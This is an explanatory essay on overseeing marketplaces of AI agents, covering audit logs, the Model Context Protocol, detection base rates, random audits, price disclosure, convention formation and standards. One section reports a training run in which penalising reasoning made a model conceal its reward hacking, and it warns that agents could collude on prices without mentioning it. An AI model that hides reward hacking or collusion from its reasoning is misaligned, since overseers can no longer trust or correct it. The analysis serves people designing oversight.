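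An intact log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder built on hashes and Merkle trees, and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but if an agent sends a message through an unmonitored channel, the log has no entry for that message. Numbering the entries would reveal deletions, but not events that were never recorded.

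Overlapping records can expose some omissions. If the supermarket's log shows an order and the wholesaler's doesn't, investigators know which order to examine. But two colluding firms could both leave out the same conversation. An overseer can prevent such omissions for certain actions by recording those actions at a point they must pass through. For instance, a marketplace that executes every sale can log every sale, even if the agents discuss prices elsewhere.

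An accurate and complete log may still not show which decision caused the harm. Investigators could rerun the wholesaler's agent with "1,200 tubs" instead of "1,200" and see whether it still ships cases. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, *AUDITA* records a hash of the model and the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Reruns might show that the mistake needed both a vague order and a careless assumption. The log would then support splitting the bill between the supermarket and the wholesaler, but it couldn't show how much each should pay.

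### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026), Duraphe credited MCP's latest release with giving companies central control over which agents can use which systems, but criticised the protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. A company might therefore know that it had authorised an agent but be unable to find out what the agent did.

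The release had partly solved the tracing problem. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace context, an identifier passed along with a request from one service to the next. If the forecast, the order and the shipment had all carried the same identifier, investigators could have matched the three firms' records. But the text of the change, published by Model Context Protocol, only sets the format for software that passes this information on and doesn't require software to do so.

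Other changes in the same release made records outside the protocol more important. MCP removed its session identifiers, which had grouped an agent's calls to a server. It also began to phase out its logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. Each request now carries the name and version of the program that sent it, but these only partly identify the sender.

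Nwodo and Garg warn against treating traces as an audit log, because systems typically keep only a sample of traces and soon delete them. If a system keeps one trace in 100, there is a 99 percent chance that it won't keep the trace of the ice cream order. They advise firms to write a permanent record of each request and include the trace identifier in it.

As of early December 2026, no later version of the protocol appeared to require such records, so firms have to add them separately. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes one option, an open-source program called cMCP. The program checks each tool call against a written policy inside a sealed part of a processor, then signs a record of the decision. Outsiders can use attestation to verify which policy the program applied without trusting the firm that ran it.

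This is stronger evidence than an ordinary log, but it doesn't cover the whole transaction. In July 2026, cMCP was still a developer preview and couldn't verify what a tool did after receiving a call. Siddique also acknowledges that attestation doesn't show that the policy was good, and that it depends on attackers having no physical access to the machine.

### Finding harm among a million interactions

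Logs are of little use if nobody can find the important entries. Suppose a marketplace handles a million interactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detection software flags 95 percent of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Interaction | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
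| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. Harmless interactions are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real alerts. At one minute per alert, the marketplace would need about 21 people working eight hours a day to review them. Those people would see so many false alarms that they might start dismissing alerts without reading them.

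Catching the last five harmful interactions would hardly improve these odds. To make half the alerts real, the marketplace would have to reduce false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless interactions to about 1 in 10,500. Adding a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would leave about 190 alerts, of which 90 are real. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as payments instead of messages.

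Identities can also make the alerts more informative. A firm with 1,000 harmless interactions a day should cause about 10 false alarms. If it causes 40, the marketplace has a good reason to investigate it first. The firm may still be innocent, because an unusual but legitimate business could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Without reliable identities, a dishonest firm could spread its activity across 100 names so that none stood out.

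### Random audits

Detection software can miss a kind of misconduct that its designers never considered. Random audits can still catch it because they don't depend on an interaction looking suspicious. If an overseer examines a random 2 percent of interactions, each violation has a 98 percent chance of going undetected. The chance that 50 violations all go undetected is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so the overseer has a 64 percent chance of catching at least one. The table shows how this chance depends on the audit rate and the number of violations.

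| Violations | 1% audited | 2% audited | 5% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 150 | 78% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

Random audits are therefore good at catching repeat offenders but likely to miss a single disastrous act. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only half, auditing 2 percent works no better than a perfect audit of 1 percent.

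Here too, a lower chance of detection requires a larger fine. If audits are the only way to catch violations and the fine covers only those the auditor finds, a 2 percent audit rate requires a fine of at least 50 times the gain from each violation. Many principals couldn't pay that. The overseer could instead examine a firm's whole log after finding one violation, which would make the expected penalty much larger without raising the audit rate.

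The overseer can also use audits to estimate how common harm is. In the marketplace above, a 2 percent sample contains 20,000 interactions a day and would include two of the 100 harmful ones on average. On about 13 percent of days it would include none, so the overseer shouldn't conclude much from one clean sample. Over a month, the sample would include about 60, enough for a reasonable estimate.

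The overseer should choose the sample only after firms have sent out the hashes of their logs. If a firm knew the sample earlier, it could alter those entries before hashing them. Large payments may deserve a higher audit rate than routine messages, since a single violation does more damage.

### When published prices help sellers

Publishing an overseer's logs so that everyone can help with the monitoring can backfire when the logs contain prices. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied an attempt by Denmark's competition authority to make the market for ready-mixed concrete more competitive. Sellers published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, typically of around a quarter or more. In October 1993, the authority decided to collect invoice prices from 18 production sites and publish them by firm, so that builders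 could find better deals.

Instead, prices for the two grades of concrete covered rose by an average of 19 percent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 percent. Prices at competing firms also moved closer together. The authority formally ended publication in December 1996.

Secret discounts make it hard for sellers to keep prices high together, because each can win customers without its rivals noticing. Publishing invoices exposes the discounts and lets rivals respond, much as the log does in the repeated game described earlier.

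Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction or higher input costs could explain the price increases. Concrete production rose by almost 20 percent in 1994, but it had been more than 50 percent higher in 1987, when it used only about 41 percent of the industry's capacity. Cement prices fell, and wages and energy prices barely changed. Concrete prices also rose much more around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local sellers, than in Copenhagen, where they covered about half the sites. The study had no comparable market where prices were not published, but the regional pattern makes a general recovery a less convincing explanation.

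Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, note that earlier studies found both price increases and decreases after governments made sellers disclose prices. The model in an earlier version, *Whom to inform about prices?* (2023), predicts that informing buyers lowers prices more when fewer of them were already well informed. They examined this at German petrol stations, using two types of fuel whose buyers differed in how much they already knew.

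Sellers may benefit when prices become predictable as well as visible. Since April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) reports that average margins on petrol then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. The evidence is early and comes from a period of crisis in energy markets, but it is a warning for a marketplace that wants to limit how often agents change prices.

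Software can use such information faster than people can. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that pricing software raised margins in markets with two or three stations only if all the stations adopted it. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28 percent for two-station markets, less than the 36 percent Reid and colleagues cite for small markets. These studies examined pricing software rather than price disclosure, so they don't show that publishing prices caused the increase.

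Shopping agents in a marketplace of AI agents can already compare thousands of offers, so publishing every past sale would probably give them little useful information, while giving sellers' agents a detailed record of one another's discounts. The overseer can require complete sales records for its own use and show buyers current offers without publishing what each customer paid.

Delays and averages offer only limited protection. The Danish authority usually published prices about three months late, but prices still rose. An average also reveals too much when there are few sellers. If two firms with equal sales have an average price of $90, the firm that charged $100 can work out that its rival charged $80.

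### Privacy and trade secrets

Complete logs can contain customers' personal data and firms' negotiating strategies. Sharif's draft keeps raw personal data out of the log by recording hashes of what an agent received and produced. The firm keeps the original text and reveals it only when an investigator needs it. The investigator can then hash the text and check that the result matches the log.

Hashing doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. If a message contains only a price between $0.01 and $1,000, a computer can hash all 100,000 possibilities in less than a second to find the match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the message before hashing it and keeping that number secret. But even if every message is hashed, the log may show which firms deal with each other and how often, if the names and times are readable.

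Encryption gives a firm more control over who can read its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. In the ice cream dispute, each firm could reveal its entries for that order and keep its other customers' orders secret.

Privacy law may also require a firm to delete personal data. In Sharif's design, the firm can replace the deleted content with a marker that preserves the chain of hashes. Investigators can still verify that an entry existed, but they can no longer read it. A dishonest firm could misuse this procedure to destroy evidence, so the overseer may want an independent party to hold an encrypted copy until the period for disputes ends. Laws that require firms to keep logs can set a minimum retention period.

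### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer could ask firms to log that text. In the ice cream case, the log might show that the wholesaler's agent had considered tubs and rejected them. A training run at Google suggests how penalising agents whose reasoning mentions misconduct could go wrong.

The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the effect on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

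Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but would have missed 112 of every 1,000 reward hacks at the start and 364 at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline in mentions. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

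An outside overseer's fines could have a similar effect through the agents' principals, even though the overseer doesn't train the agents. If a marketplace fined sellers whenever their agents mentioned matching a rival's price in the logs, sellers would have a reason to choose or train agents that matched prices without mentioning it, which would keep prices high and remove the evidence.

Fines should therefore depend on what agents do, such as the prices they set or the payments they make. Investigators can still read agents' reasoning to understand a mistake or decide where to look next. But if investigators regularly use it to find violations that they then punish, firms will prefer agents that write less. Random audits of actions weaken that incentive, because an agent that leaves its misconduct out of its reasoning is just as likely to be audited as one that writes it down.

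## Choosing default protocols that agents will converge on

The ice cream order would have done no harm if all three firms' agents had used one order form with a required field for the unit. An overseer can make such a form the default protocol. Audits and fines cost money for as long as they last, but agents can keep to a default without either if each would do worse by departing from it.

### Meeting in New York without a plan

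In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to match the choice of a partner they couldn't contact. When they had to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without agreeing on a place or time, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Meeting at noon is no better than meeting at three, but each person expects the other to think of noon. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents, for example, came from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central.

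An overseer can create a focal point by announcing a convention, such as writing the day first in every date. The announcement should be public, because if a marketplace wrote to each firm privately, no firm would know whether the others had received the same message.

A default won't last where an agent can gain by departing from it. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, contrast conventions such as which side of the road to drive on with the race for speed among trading firms. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. A default of 16 milliseconds would not have lasted, because the first firm to go faster would have taken the others' profits.

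Anagnou and Salge propose running a system many times from similar starting conditions. If different runs settle on different outcomes, the agents have a convention, and a default could influence which one they adopt. If every run settles on the same outcome, the overseer probably has to change the interaction, for example by processing trades in batches so that being a few milliseconds faster no longer matters. But an outcome that agents never reach on their own might still last once they reach it, so an overseer should also start all the agents on the preferred outcome and see whether they stay.

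### How many partners must adopt a protocol

Protocols can differ in quality as well as popularity. Suppose agents can choose between a safer protocol that checks identities before each exchange and a faster one that doesn't. Two agents gain 3 each if they both use the safer protocol, and 4 each if they both use the faster one, because they skip the checks. If they use different protocols, they can't deal with each other and gain nothing. Some exchanges under the faster protocol harm outsiders, so the overseer prefers the safer one.

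Let p be the share of possible partners that use the safer protocol. An agent that meets partners at random expects 3p if it chooses the safer protocol and 4(1 − p) if it chooses the rival. The safer protocol is at least as good a choice when 3p ≥ 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 4/7 (about 57 percent). If half the firms use it, they gain by switching to the rival, but if 60 percent use it, the remaining firms gain by joining them.

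An overseer could pay firms 1 for each exchange they attempt on the safer protocol, whether or not the partner can respond. The condition becomes 3p + 1 ≥ 4(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 3/7, or about 43 percent. Paying only for successful exchanges lowers it less, to one half, because early adopters still earn nothing when their partner cannot respond. However, if attempts are paid, firms may make pointless ones to collect the money.

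The subsidy can be temporary, because once adoption is safely above 57 percent, firms will keep using the safer protocol without it. But if nobody uses that protocol yet, the first firm to switch gives up 4 per exchange and gains nothing, so a subsidy alone would have to be at least that large.

Announcing the protocol early is cheaper, because firms that haven't yet invested in either option choose based on what they expect others to do. The overseer can make the announcement more believable by converting its own services first and publicly naming firms that have committed. It can also use its purchasing power. If public bodies make up a fifth of all partners and accept only the safer protocol, 46 percent of the remaining partners need to adopt it, instead of 57 percent.

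A bridge is software that translates between protocols so that agents using different ones can still deal with each other. It reduces the loss from a mismatch but can make the safer protocol harder to establish. If each side gains 2 from a translated exchange, firms lose less by staying on the rival protocol, and the threshold rises to two thirds. If the rival's users must pay for the translation and so gain nothing from the exchange, the threshold falls to two fifths.

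| What the overseer does | Share of partners that must use the safer protocol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4/7 (57%) |
| Pays 1 for each successful exchange on it | 1/2 (50%) |
| Pays 1 for each attempted exchange on it | 3/7 (43%) |
| Builds a bridge worth 2 to each side | 2/3 (67%) |
| Builds a bridge worth 2 to the safer protocol's users and 0 to the rival's | 2/5 (40%) |

A bridge also can't add information that the original message lacked. If an agent on the rival protocol sends no proof of identity, the translated message won't contain any either. The overseer could allow bridged exchanges only when the stakes are low.

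Real firms deal mostly with certain kinds of partners rather than with random ones. A fish wholesaler deals mostly with fishing companies and restaurants, so it may find the safer protocol worthwhile when 70 percent of those firms use it, even if only 20 percent of the whole marketplace does. An overseer with a small budget may therefore do better to get every firm in one trade, such as the fish trade, to adopt the protocol than to spread the subsidy across all trades.

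### Whether language models find the same focal points

Agents made by different companies may not agree on what stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models either to pick any answer, to guess a partner's answer or to try to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in different orders.

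The score is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Suppose ten people answer a question with five options, and eight choose one answer while two choose another. A randomly chosen pair will match 64 percent of the time, so the score is 3.2. Random choices would score about 1 and complete agreement would score 5.

The seven models in the main comparison coordinated better than people when asked only to pick an answer. People tend to pick answers that mean something to them personally, so their choices vary more. When asked to match a partner, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models favoured options in the middle and people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

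Asking the models to choose the option most salient to humans made little difference, but asking for the most culturally relevant option raised their scores to or above human levels. This improvement applies to the people in those experiments, and different options may stand out to people elsewhere.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help OpenAI's two gpt-oss models either, and sometimes lowered their scores. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, two copies with this habit could choose different answers. An overseer can avoid this problem by showing every agent the options in the same order or, better, by marking one option as the default.

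Model size mattered more in a second game, in which two players divide disks on a board. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues paired the gpt-oss models with recorded choices by students. Both models earned about the same for themselves, 28.5 on average, but the human side earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. Measuring only the agent's own payoff would have missed this difference.

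### How groups of agents settle on a convention

Conventions can also develop without anyone announcing them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent could remember only its own recent encounters, yet populations settled on one name. They settled on some names more often than chance would predict, even where individual agents had no initial preference for them. Testing one agent alone therefore may not reveal which convention a group will adopt.

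The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched to that name. The number needed varied widely with the model and with how strongly the agents favoured the existing name. In similar experiments with people, Centola and co-authors (2018) found that a committed group of about a quarter of the population could overturn a convention.

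A simple calculation shows why a minority can be enough to change a convention. Suppose each agent remembers its last five partners and uses whichever of two conventions most of them used. If 10 percent of agents are committed to the new convention, fewer than 1 percent of the others will have met at least three of them in their last five encounters, and the new convention stalls at about 11 percent of the population. If 25 percent are committed, about 10 percent of the others switch at first. This makes the new convention more common, so more agents switch, until all of them use it. In this model the tipping point is about 17 percent. If agents remembered only their last partner, a committed group of any size would eventually convert all the others.

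An overseer could use this effect by running enough of its own agents on a safer protocol, but an attacker could also register thousands of agents that follow a convention in the attacker's favor. Tying agents' identities to legal owners makes such a campaign easier to notice, though one large firm could still run enough agents under its own name to shift the convention.

How agents are connected also matters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on each of eight networks, where neighbours tried to choose the same letter from a set of ten. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Every agent had three neighbours, but four networks had short paths between all agents, while the other four, which the study calls centralised, had tight clusters or longer paths. The researchers ran 432 simulations in total,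 with agents remembering their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters.

More rival conventions survived in centralised networks. Longer memory made agents in these networks settle sooner, but different groups settled on different conventions. In better-connected networks, longer memory made agents settle more slowly. Agents inside clusters matched their neighbours more often than agents linking clusters did.

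Human conventions can divide in the same way. Anagnou and Salge describe survey data from more than 300 Indian villages where labourers farm land in return for part of the crop. Almost everyone in a village split the crop in the same proportions, but villages with similar soil and rainfall used different proportions.

An overseer who measures only how often agents' protocols match could mistake several local standards for a common one. If 95 percent of exchanges are within clusters, protocols could match 95 percent of the time even if no two clusters had compatible protocols. The overseer should measure exchanges between clusters separately, and help the agents that connect clusters with conversion first.

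Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that a rule based on what an agent expects its partner to do explains the agents' choices well. This suggests a believable announcement could influence those choices. But the prompt told agents to use their history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which may have produced the result. The study also used only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old.

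### The protocols that agents use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best-established default for connecting agents to tools. Without a common protocol, a developer who wants 50 kinds of agent to use 200 tools might need 10,000 separate connectors. A common protocol reduces this to 250 interfaces, one for each kind of agent and one for each tool.

Anthropic released MCP in 2024 and transferred it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers still control its technical direction. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* says the protocol grew rapidly partly because it was open from the start. By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through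 MCP, though this count doesn't measure how often agents used those tools.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, web address and login method. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, with the support of more than 100 companies. Despite this support, the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted still rarely connected agents on purpose.

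Several payment protocols compete or overlap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol carries the signed spending limits described earlier. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shopper buy from a merchant inside a chatbot. With x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. *Someone Mapped Who Is Standardizing Agentic Commerce* (Lane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the field was crowded enough that someone had mapped the organisations involved.

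The table compares the protocols' safety rules in their 2025 versions.

| Protocol | Who launched or governs it | A safety feature it requires | What it leaves optional or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation; maintainers decide technical matters | A server that uses MCP's access control must reject credentials meant for another service | Access control is optional; no compulsory audit log |
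| Agent2Agent | Linux Foundation | Encrypted connections in live use | Signatures on agents' cards are optional; no verified legal owner |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Launched by Google | Signed proof of what the principal approved | No check that a purchase suits the principal |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Launched by OpenAI and Stripe | Payment permission limited by merchant, amount and time | No check that a purchase suits the principal |
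| x402 | Launched by Coinbase, which then planned a foundation with Cloudflare | Payment before delivery | No identity for the person or company behind the payment |

Wider adoption of the protocols will make the message format reliable, but it won't by itself close the gaps in safety features shown in the last column. Developers will fix an agent that gets the format wrong, because it can't complete its task. They have less reason to add an audit log, because an agent works just as well without one and the people who need the log may be outsiders.

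An overseer can change this by making a safety feature a condition of connecting. If most agents on a marketplace refuse to deal with agents that have unsigned cards, those agents lose business, and signing becomes as self-enforcing as using the right format. The adoption threshold applies here too, because a firm that refuses unsigned cards when hardly anyone signs them mostly hurts itself. The marketplace may therefore have to require signatures from everyone on the same day.

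Optional additions can undermine this approach. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* lists a framework for extensions among the main changes in the July 2026 version, which broke with earlier versions. The first official extension, released in January 2026, lets tools show interactive screens. The foundation says its neutral governance enabled OpenAI and Anthropic to work on that extension together. Extensions make it easier to add features, but two agents could both follow MCP while only one supports an extension that checks identity. An overseer should therefore name the version and extensions it requires, rather than asking firms to "support MCP".

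### NIST and other standards bodies

A government can create a focal point without passing a law. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which has three parts. NIST holds meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards so that it can write voluntary guidelines for industry. It works with developers to remove barriers between protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source protocols. NIST also researches agent identity and tests agents' security.

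The identity work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents and asked for comments by 2 April. By late October, NIST had published the second post in a blog series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A working demonstration could help more than a written guideline, because firms could copy it and expect others to do the same.

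NIST also published advice with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, on agents that exceed their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary and concern how laboratories handle incidents, so they don't fill the gaps in MCP or A2A.

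Anyone looking for these documents needs to know two sets of names, because a presidential order in September 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The October advice therefore refers to "SI agents" and uses a new name for NIST's centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which apparently replaces the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

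Many other organisations write standards for agents, including ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation and the International Telecommunication Union (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). Flanagan examined the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force and found less direct duplication between them than one might expect. Different groups often work on different layers, such as identity, discovery or permission to use content, so an overseer may need to select one standard for each layer and check that they work together.

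### When a weak standard is hard to replace

Firms can stay locked in to a protocol even when they would all prefer another. Suppose developers improve the safer protocol until two firms that both use it each get a payoff of 5, compared with 4 if both use the rival. If everyone uses the rival, the first firm to switch has no one to match with, so its payoff still falls from 4 to 0. The safer protocol is worth choosing only when at least 4/9 of a firm's partners (about 44 percent) use it.

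Setting a common date can get everyone to switch protocols. On 1 January 1983, all the computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had to switch to the protocols the internet still uses. The network was small and had a central authority. Email has been much harder to change. Its 1982 standard let senders write any return address, which made forgery easy. In the 2000s, engineers developed ways to authenticate senders, but many senders didn't use them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from anyone who sent large volumes of mail to their users.

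The email example suggests fixing a weak standard early and giving each version an expiry date. Agent protocols are still new enough to do this. MCP's maintainers were able to make a breaking change in July 2026, though every firm that had built on the old version then had to decide whether to convert. An overseer that supports both versions should announce when it will drop the old one, because otherwise slow adopters have little reason to switch.

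### Rival standards and dominant firms

Competition between standards can reveal which one works best, but it can also divide agents into groups that can't deal with one another. China has released seven national standards covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). NIST's initiative aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable* reports that the three American companies have formed a consortium. OpenAI and Microsoft already belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, so the new group may complement the foundation's protocols rather than replace them.

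A firm can avoid choosing by building agents that support several protocols. Each agent is then only as secure as the weakest protocol it accepts, because an attacker can choose that protocol. For example, an agent that accepts both signed and unsigned orders gains little protection from the signatures. The firm could accept the weaker protocol for questions about opening hours but not for payments.

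Even under neutral governance, a few firms may shape a standard to suit themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. The foundation added 97 members in early 2026. Keeping technical decisions with the maintainers prevents members from buying a change through the board. But large firms can pay engineers to work on a protocol full-time, which small firms and consumer groups usually can't afford.

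A dominant firm might also control how agents find one another without changing the protocol. The *ARD Specification* describes a way for agents to search directories for tools and other agents, but makes it optional for a directory to offer a full list of its entries. Without that list, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a directory had omitted a rival's agents or ranked its owner's agents first. An overseer that runs or licenses a directory could require the list and compare it with the search results.

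### One flaw in every agent

When everyone uses the same software, a single mistake can expose them all. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to MCP servers on other computers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times.

Using several protocols changes the pattern of failures more than it changes how many agents are exposed on average. Suppose any protocol has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all agents use one protocol, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are exposed. If they are split equally among ten protocols with independent flaws, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one group is exposed, but almost no chance that all ten are. On average, a tenth of the agents are exposed in both cases.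 A market may survive many small failures more easily than one that stops all trading.

The flaw in mcp-remote was in one program, not in MCP itself. An overseer can keep a common protocol and reduce the risk by encouraging several independently written implementations. Independent implementations don't help if the protocol's own rules are unsafe. The overseer then needs a tested way to turn off the affected feature everywhere, and an older or simpler procedure that essential services can use in the meantime.

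### Easier connections, more connections

A common protocol makes agents easier to connect, so firms will probably connect more of them. There are 190 possible pairs among 20 agents and 19,900 among 200. Each new link is another route by which an error or a planted instruction can spread. A link may also complete a "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out) that was previously split between different firms' agents.

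Supporters of common protocols can reply that firms will connect their agents anyway, and that thousands of custom connectors would be harder to inspect than one standard. This argument is good where a marketplace or firm checks what passes through the standard connection, but weaker where the protocol spreads first and developers promise to add checks later. Links between firms' agents were in limited use in mid-2026, which gave overseers some time to decide whether checks would come before wide adoption. A marketplace could, for instance, let new agents connect to five others at first and raise the limit only after its monitoring has kept up with the traffic.

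### Voluntary rules that crawlers ignore

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages not to access. The convention dates from 1994, and an official standard followed in 2022. The standard states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can read the file and still ignore it.

For many years, most large search engines obeyed robots.txt, partly because they needed websites' goodwill. Companies collecting text for AI have less reason to, since they may take a page without sending the site any visitors. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI crawlers, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3 percent at the end of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from concern about the problem, and its figures cover only the sites it serves, but the increase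 is consistent with AI companies having less incentive to comply.

Robots.txt has some features of a successful default: it is simple, widely known and takes almost no effort to follow. But a crawler that ignores it still gets the page, whereas an agent that ignores a shared message format can't communicate with the agents that rely on it. For any proposed default, an overseer can ask what a selfish agent would immediately lose if it stopped complying. If the answer is nothing, the rule needs a check that the agent can't skip, such as a server that refuses requests without a valid signature, or a legal duty backed by penalties.

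## Making the rules binding through contracts, standards and law

A crawler can ignore robots.txt without penalty unless someone imposes one. Who can do that, and how fast, depends on the kind of rule broken. Suppose an overseer wants every order between two firms' agents to state its unit, and both firms to keep a record. This rule could start as one firm's policy and later become a contract term, a condition for a certificate or a law.

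### How a rule gains force

| Level | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | One firm's agents and staff | The firm disables the agent or disciplines an employee | Seconds to days |
| Platform terms and other contracts | Firms that agreed to them | Suspension, loss of a deposit, a lawsuit | Minutes for a suspension; often more than a year for a lawsuit |
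| Certification and procurement | Firms that want the certificate or the customer | Loss of the certificate or the next contract | Weeks to years |
| Statute | Everyone the law covers | Fines, orders to withdraw a product, claims for damages | Months to years |

A supermarket can program its software to block any order that doesn't state a unit. The rule has no effect on the wholesaler's agent, and outsiders usually can't sue the supermarket for breaking its own policy.

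A marketplace can put the rule in its terms, reject incomplete orders and suspend a seller within minutes. It can also forbid conduct that the law allows, such as repeatedly matching rivals' price rises. Fines large enough to deter are harder to impose by contract, because courts in many countries can reduce or refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the harm. Suspension may therefore work better. A contract binds only the parties to it, so shoppers who overpaid because sellers colluded would normally have to rely on competition law.

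A certifier tests a product and can withdraw its approval. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a market-based version of certification with independent verification organisations. Certifiers that compete for clients may be tempted to go easy on them, so an overseer has to check the certifiers too.

A certificate matters most when large customers insist on it. But Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that buyers have no standard way to specify how an agent should behave among other agents, or to check its behavior after delivery. Nugteren proposes templates that cover identification, logging and safeguards for coordination. A hospital could use one to require that a supplier test its agent with two other companies' agents and hand over logs within a day of a dispute.

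Standards can also acquire legal force. In the European Union, regulators will presume that a firm meets its duties under the AI Act if it follows the matching official standard (Data Protection Report, 2026). But the standards are late, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found that no outside certifiers had been officially designated under the Act by early 2026.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

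The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission treats agents as ordinary AI systems, usually built on a general-purpose model, and calls its views preliminary. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring (Annex III).

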